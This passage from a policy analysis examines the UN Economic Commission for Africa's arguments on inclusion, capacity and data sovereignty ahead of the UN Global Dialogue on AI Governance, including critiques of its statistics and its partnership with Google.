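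The co-chairs wrote of AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications", the same six dimensions ECA had listed among the topics for its regional meeting. Both probably took the list from the General Assembly's resolution, so the match is weak evidence of ECA's influence. Many governments outside Africa also wanted help with capacity, which explains the emphasis on it more simply than ECA's lobbying does. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site.

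Agreement that investment is needed has not yet led to a commitment to pay for it. The Advisory Body's fund would depend on contributions, and the United States did not offer one in its statement. Its representative, Katie Strickland, spoke of voluntary cooperation with industry and of spreading American AI through bilateral diplomacy. This approach could still bring African countries useful technology, but each country would have to negotiate separately.

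### Whether a regional declaration helps

ECA's regional dialogue probably came too late to affect the basic design of the Global Dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on its mandate in 2025, and the co-chairs began consulting governments on the first session in January 2026. The Group of 77 had given its views by mid-January in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). Participants in ECA's dialogue could still comment on the draft themes and structure, which ECA included in the meeting documents, but the Geneva session was only about two months away.

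They were also competing with other African initiatives. The Kigali declaration that Ingabire cited had 54 signatories, including the AU, and was accompanied by the announcement of a US$60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Africa Declaration of Artificial Intelligence Launched to Drive Continental Governance and Innovation*. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies that helped to organise it, also backs an Africa AI Council, which is meant to coordinate AI policy across the continent. The AU has held a high-level dialogue on AI and issued its own communiqué, as described in its *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration*. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* that the advocacy organisation Niyel announced a shared framework for six French-speaking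 West African countries on the first day in Geneva.

African diplomats also speak for groups from outside the continent. Zambia's ambassador spoke in Geneva for a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which China promotes. Like ECA, the group wants more help for developing countries, but it also objects to unilateral economic measures, which has more to do with disputes between large powers.

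The case for ECA's meeting is that small delegations need an agreed brief. In Geneva, individual countries had three minutes each before the organisers switched off the microphone. They cut off Kenya's minister just after he had named the AU among the processes the Dialogue should bring together, and they also cut off Congo's foreign minister. A government with few AI specialists would benefit from a short list of requests that its neighbours were also making. Speakers for regional groups got five minutes, so a common text could also have given the African Group more to say.

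Before the Geneva meeting, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* also argued for a coordinated position, but one based on the AU's Continental AI Strategy. That seems the better approach because African governments have already approved the strategy, and ECA could help turn it into a few specific requests without another declaration. The AUC and African diplomats in New York would need to help write the brief. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, two months earlier in the year than the first, so the brief would need to be ready by about the end of 2026.

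## ECA's arguments on inclusion, capacity and data sovereignty

African diplomats who ask for seats or money at the next Global Dialogue will have to give reasons. ECA offers three: Africans should help make the rules on AI, they need skills and infrastructure to do this well, and they should control their own data. ECA has not set these out as formal arguments, but its reasoning is fairly clear from the Cape Town declaration of 2023 and the texts of the finance ministers' conference in Tangier in April 2026.

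The Tangier texts have more political weight. ECA's *Report of the Conference of African Ministers of Finance* (2026) lists representatives of 39 of the 54 member states. The ministers adopted their closing statement unanimously, but it is not a common African position.

### Inclusion

The Cape Town participants wanted African representatives to "participate more in global governance negotiations and processes". The Tangier conference wanted Africa to help govern the digital economy and to gain from it "on its own terms", according to ECA's *In Tangier, African finance ministers close 58th session* (2026). Both demands rest on the argument that African countries should have more say because AI affects Africans, people should have a say in rules that affect them, and African countries have had little so far.

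ECA mostly takes for granted a moral premise that the Advisory Body stated openly, that equity requires more voices in decisions about "technology that affects us". The Advisory Body also gave a practical reason, which may be more persuasive to rich countries. Rules that cover only part of the world can't prevent a race to the bottom on safety, or deal with incidents that begin in one country and do harm in another.

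The best-known evidence that Africa has had little say is the Advisory Body's 2024 count of which countries had taken part in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The G7 countries had taken part in all seven, and 118 countries had taken part in none.

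| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 193 | 118 | 61% |

African countries make up 28% of UN members (54 of 193) but 41% of the countries excluded from all the initiatives (48 of 118). If exclusion were unrelated to region, about 33 African countries would be excluded, 15 fewer than actually are. But Asia-Pacific countries are nearly as overrepresented, with 28% of the membership and 37% of the excluded countries. The count is therefore better evidence of a divide between rich and developing countries than of a specifically African problem, and it supports the Group of 77's case as much as the African Group's.

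The result also depends heavily on what the Advisory Body left out. It did not count UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI or the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024. Every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, so counting those resolutions would have reduced the number of non-participating countries to zero. The Advisory Body also excluded regional agreements and did not count a country as taking part just because it belonged to the AU or the European Union.

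Some of the seven initiatives came from groups that most countries cannot join, such as the G7. Including them didn't inflate the figure of 118, because adding an initiative to the sample can't increase the number of countries that are in none. The count shows that most African countries were absent from the groups in which rich countries did much of their early work on AI, but not that they were absent from AI governance altogether.

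The Advisory Body's count doesn't measure influence either, because it included any country that had endorsed the relevant text, whether that country had drafted it or only signed it. The GDC negotiations suggest that even a central role brings limited influence, since Zambia helped write the drafts and the target for cheap internet access still disappeared. But a delegation in the room sees drafts early, can trade concessions and, when governments decide by consensus, can hold out for a change. A country outside the room can do none of this, so African governments are right to want seats, as long as they keep working for influence once they have them.

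Another difficulty is that the moral premise concerns people, while the seats usually go to governments. A farmer whose loan application an AI system has rejected may want strict rules on automated lending, but her government may prefer to attract the lender. The argument therefore supports a role for African civil society as well as African states. ECA accepts this in principle, and the Cape Town participants asked for internet governance to involve many kinds of stakeholders.

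### Capacity

ECA's second argument is that countries can benefit from AI, and negotiate well about it, only if they have skilled people, computing power, electricity and usable data. Most African countries are short of these, so ECA argues that governments and their partners should invest in them. The Cape Town participants linked this to governance, writing that Africa and other regions needed to acquire "the relevant national and global governance capacity". In Tangier the argument was mainly about growth. Hanan Morsy, ECA's chief economist, said that the main obstacle was a limited ability to absorb technology, adapt it and spread it through the economy, rather than a lack of access to it.

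ECA's general argument is convincing, but some of its numbers are not. Stephen Karingi, who heads its macroeconomic division, told the ministers that a 1% rise in an index of readiness for frontier technologies could add about 2.26 percentage points to productivity growth, with the effect appearing over three to four years. If that held for larger changes, a 5% rise would add more than 11 points, which is hard to believe. Countries that score well on such an index usually also have better schools and institutions, and the effects of these on productivity are difficult to separate from the effect of readiness.

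The ministers used two other figures to show how far Africa is behind. One is that the continent has less than 1% of the world's data centres but about a fifth of its people. Their footnote cites a 2025 post by Hiedberg Insights on Medium, a website where anyone can publish. That is a poor source for a ministerial statement, even if the figure is roughly right.

It is also unclear what the 1% refers to. The ministers applied it to the number of data centres, but Bafana's *UNECA Warns Africa Risks Remaining Uncompetitive, Urges AI Adoption* cites ECA as saying that Africa has less than 1% of data centre capacity. In *African leaders champion sovereign data to strengthen economic security and continental integration* (2026), ECA puts Africa's share of the data generated worldwide at less than 1%. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the conference that African data makes up about 1%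 of the data used to train AI. All four statements could be true, but they refer to different things. Capacity is the most useful measure for AI, because a count of data centres gives a small server room the same weight as a huge computing campus.

The other figure is that 50% of African countries have put information and communications technology into their school curricula, compared with 85% of countries elsewhere. The ministers took it from an article that Salah-Eddine Kandri published with the World Bank in October 2019. This source is more respectable, but it was over six years old when the ministers cited the figure in the present tense, and several countries may have changed their curricula since. The figure also doesn't measure whether schools have computers, electricity or teachers who can use them.

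ECA's *Economic Report on Africa 2026* (2026) makes a stronger case on skills. Its executive summary contains neither of the two figures, but it reports that only 13% of African children can read and understand a simple story by age ten. Enrolment in higher education is 9%, compared with 42% worldwide, and Africa accounts for about 1.3% of global research and development spending. The summary gives no sources for these estimates. If they are roughly right, the shortage of AI specialists begins in primary school, and short courses for officials can do little about it.

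#### ECA's remedies

The ministers invited African countries to plan shared regional data centres and high-performance computing, because separate national systems cost too much. They also wanted computer science in primary and secondary schools, practical training in AI and robotics, and better digital skills for teachers. These proposals are sensible, particularly for small countries, but the statement includes no budget or timetable for them. Countries sharing a data centre would also have to agree on which of them hosts it and gets the jobs.

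ECA's best-known project of this kind is the AI research centre at Denis Sassou-Nguesso University in Kintélé, near Brazzaville. Its backers include UNESCO, the UN's industrial development and telecommunications agencies, and the Jack Ma Foundation, the charity of Alibaba's Chinese founder. ECA wanted the centre to offer master's degrees and do research on health, farming and climate for the whole continent. ECA's *AI Research Center, Congo Brazaville* also lists a coordinated plan for AI education across Africa as an aim.

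At the centre's opening in 2022, Julie Owono, a digital rights campaigner, welcomed it but asked for "real resources" for research and training instead of announcements, according to ActuIA's *Congo*. Her concern still seems fair, because ECA's AI website mostly describes what the centre will do and gives no figures for graduates, research papers or computers. The centre may have achieved more than the website shows, but ECA can't use the centre as proof that its approach works until it publishes results.

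#### The partnership with Google

ECA depends on outside money, including from Google, for much of this work. In *ECA and Google partner to unlock Africa's AI potential* (2025), ECA announced a course called "AI Sprinters" that would teach members of parliament and officials in key ministries the basics of AI and cloud computing (renting computing power and storage from a provider) and how to write policies for responsible AI.

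The course shares the subtitle "Capturing the economic opportunity of AI in emerging markets" with Google's report *AI Sprinters*. The report recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", under which governments would normally choose cloud services over their own servers. In *Our new report on AI's opportunity for developing countries*, Google also asks governments to allow trusted data flows across borders. Both may be good advice, but Google sells cloud services and would benefit if governments followed it. The shared subtitle doesn't prove that the course teaches the same recommendations. ECA could show whether it does by publishing the course materials.

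The partnership has since grown. In November 2025 ECA and the UN's economic and social department began work on a Regional Data Commons, which will bring together public datasets from across Africa. Google's charitable arm is giving $750,000 and the project will use Google's Data Commons technology, according to ECA's *ECA and Google deepen strategic collaboration* (2025). In the same piece, ECA wrote that its joint advocacy with Google on AI policy had "contributed directly to Africa's unified positions". It cited the 2025 Cotonou Declaration, from an African review of the UN's information society process, and the African Internet Governance Forum's inputs.

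This is one of ECA's clearest claims to have influenced an African position. It is hard to check, because ECA did not identify which passages came from the joint work. It is also uncomfortable because, if it is true, an American company with a large commercial interest helped shape positions that are supposed to express what Africans want.

The case for taking Google's money is that African statistical offices need it now. ECA describes their data as fragmented and their capacity as uneven, and governments cannot plan schools or clinics well without good statistics. Google's support has also paid for robotics programmes that ECA estimates have reached more than 40,000 students. Refusing the money would not by itself produce an African alternative.

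The data project seems worth having if national offices keep ownership of their datasets and can move them to other software. Policy training and joint advocacy are harder to defend, because they concern rules that Google would have to follow. The sums are small enough that governments or an African development bank could pay for the training and advocacy. If they don't, ECA could at least invite Google's competitors and critics to teach alongside Google.

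### Data sovereignty

ECA bases its argument for data sovereignty on the claim that most African data is stored in data centres outside the continent. In the Economic Report, ECA argues that this compromises national security and privacy and makes African countries more dependent on foreign technology. ECA's Mama Keita added in Tangier that storing data abroad costs more, slows transmission and is a particular problem for medical, financial and security data. ECA concludes that African countries should store and process more of their data themselves and keep more of its economic value.

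#### From the 2023 declaration to the 2026 statement

The Cape Town participants had seemed to take the opposite view. They listed data localisation with censorship and geoblocking (blocking websites according to the user's location), and thought that such measures widened the gap between privileged and underserved Africans. They asked governments to make it easier to send data across borders, subject to minimum standards of protection, and to study how localisation affects privacy, innovation and growth. But they did not reject data sovereignty, and wanted governments then to develop a "balanced approach" that took account of both sovereignty and the benefits of cross-border flows.

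In Tangier, the ministers wanted governments to regard the infrastructure behind frontier technologies as a public good and a "strategic sovereign asset". They warned that keeping most African data outside the region brings cybersecurity threats and technological dependence. But they also wanted common standards for data governance across the African free trade area, and data protection laws that balance cross-border flows, national security and privacy.

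Both texts ask for balance, so the change is one of emphasis rather than position. The main concern in 2023 was governments closing off parts of the internet, and by 2026 it was dependence on foreigners. The ministers did not ask for laws that would keep data inside a country, and a government can encourage companies to build data centres at home without forbidding them to send data abroad. But the ministers did add national security to what governments should weigh, which could make restrictions easier to justify.

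Officials, companies and civil society groups contributed to the Cape Town text, while the Tangier statement came from ministers responsible for finance and planning. The differences between the two texts do not show that ECA changed its position.

The ministers amended the Tangier statement before adopting it, but hardly changed the parts on data. ECA's *Draft ministerial statement* (2026) already had the same wording on sovereign assets, shared data centres and cross-border flows. In the paragraph on Africa's share of data centres, the ministers only replaced "incurred" with "generates" in describing the risks of foreign storage to sensitive data. Their main additions condemned unilateral sanctions on some African countries, which they blamed for limiting access to finance and technology, and mentioned a new declaration on raising domestic revenue. The language on data sovereignty therefore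 came from whoever prepared the draft, probably ECA's staff or the committee of experts.

Some people want to go further than the statement. At a round table in Tangier, Mozambique's communications minister, Américo Muchanga, said that countries should decide which data must stay on their own premises or in "sovereign clouds". A UN article republished as allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026) defines sovereign data as data stored, processed and governed within the continent. If governments turned that definition into law, the result would be data localisation on a continental scale and a real change in position.

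#### Would local storage give Africans control?

A data centre in Africa may belong to a foreign company, run foreign software and depend on foreign engineers for repairs. The company's home government might be able to order it to hand over data, and the company could raise its prices once customers found it hard to leave. ECA's Regional Data Commons shows the problem on a small scale, since it will hold African data but run on Google's technology. Local storage can still help, because courts and regulators can more easily inspect a building in their own country.

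Thigo offered part of an answer when he asked for local processing and "auditable systems", which outsiders can check. A government can also encrypt its data and keep the keys, and write contracts that let it change suppliers. These measures give it some control wherever the servers are. In their statement, the ministers ask for more investment in data centres and in the domestic capacity to build them, but don't say who should own them.

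Another idea from the round table was the data embassy, in which a country keeps servers abroad but retains legal authority over them. This could help small countries that can't afford their own data centres. It also weakens the case for local storage, because it assumes that a good legal agreement can protect data in another country. If so, the data's safety depends mostly on the agreement and how well the host respects it.

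#### Cost and electricity

Local data centres are expensive and need a lot of reliable power, which many African countries don't have even for homes and factories. Adil El Youssefi of Cassava Technologies told the round table that Africa needs ten times as many data centres to meet demand from governments. He may be right, but his company builds and runs data centres. Keita's point that foreign storage is costly doesn't show that local storage would be cheaper, because neither she nor the ministers gave the full cost of storing data in Africa, including backup power.

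ECA replies that data centres and power plants can help to pay for each other. Investors are more willing to finance a solar or hydroelectric plant when a large customer, such as a data centre, has promised to buy the electricity. The ministers encouraged such contracts, and wanted data centres to use renewable energy without straining national grids. African Business' *Frontier technologies offer Africa a way out of low productivity* (2026) notes that this will take more cooperation between countries. The plan is plausible in places with enough sun or suitable rivers and a buyer that investors trust. In April 2026, though, the ministers were still asking ECA to work out with the AU how much energy the data centres would need.

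Governments also need to find the money. According to allAfrica's *Africa Risks Missing AI Revolution*, ECA urged them to borrow more, collect more tax, and use pension and sovereign wealth funds. But ECA warns in its Economic Report that high debt payments leave governments little room to spend. Shared regional centres are the most convincing answer to the cost problem because several countries can split the bill, though they will not satisfy a government that wants all its data kept within its borders.

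#### Surveillance

ECA treats foreign storage as a threat to privacy, which it can be, but a person's own government may be the greater threat. Keeping data in the country can make it easier for the government to spy on people, and a journalist or opposition politician may be safer with messages on a server abroad than in a state-owned data centre at home. Local storage can therefore give an African state more control over data without giving more to the Africans whom the data describes.

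The Cape Town participants paid more attention to individuals. They listed people's rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, and opposed internet shutdowns. The Tangier ministers did ask for independent data protection authorities and for laws that governments would enforce. An authority that can refuse a request from the police would be a good safeguard, but ECA cannot make any country create one or respect its decisions. Regional data centres might also help if no single government controlled them and the countries agreed beforehand whose courts could order access to the data.
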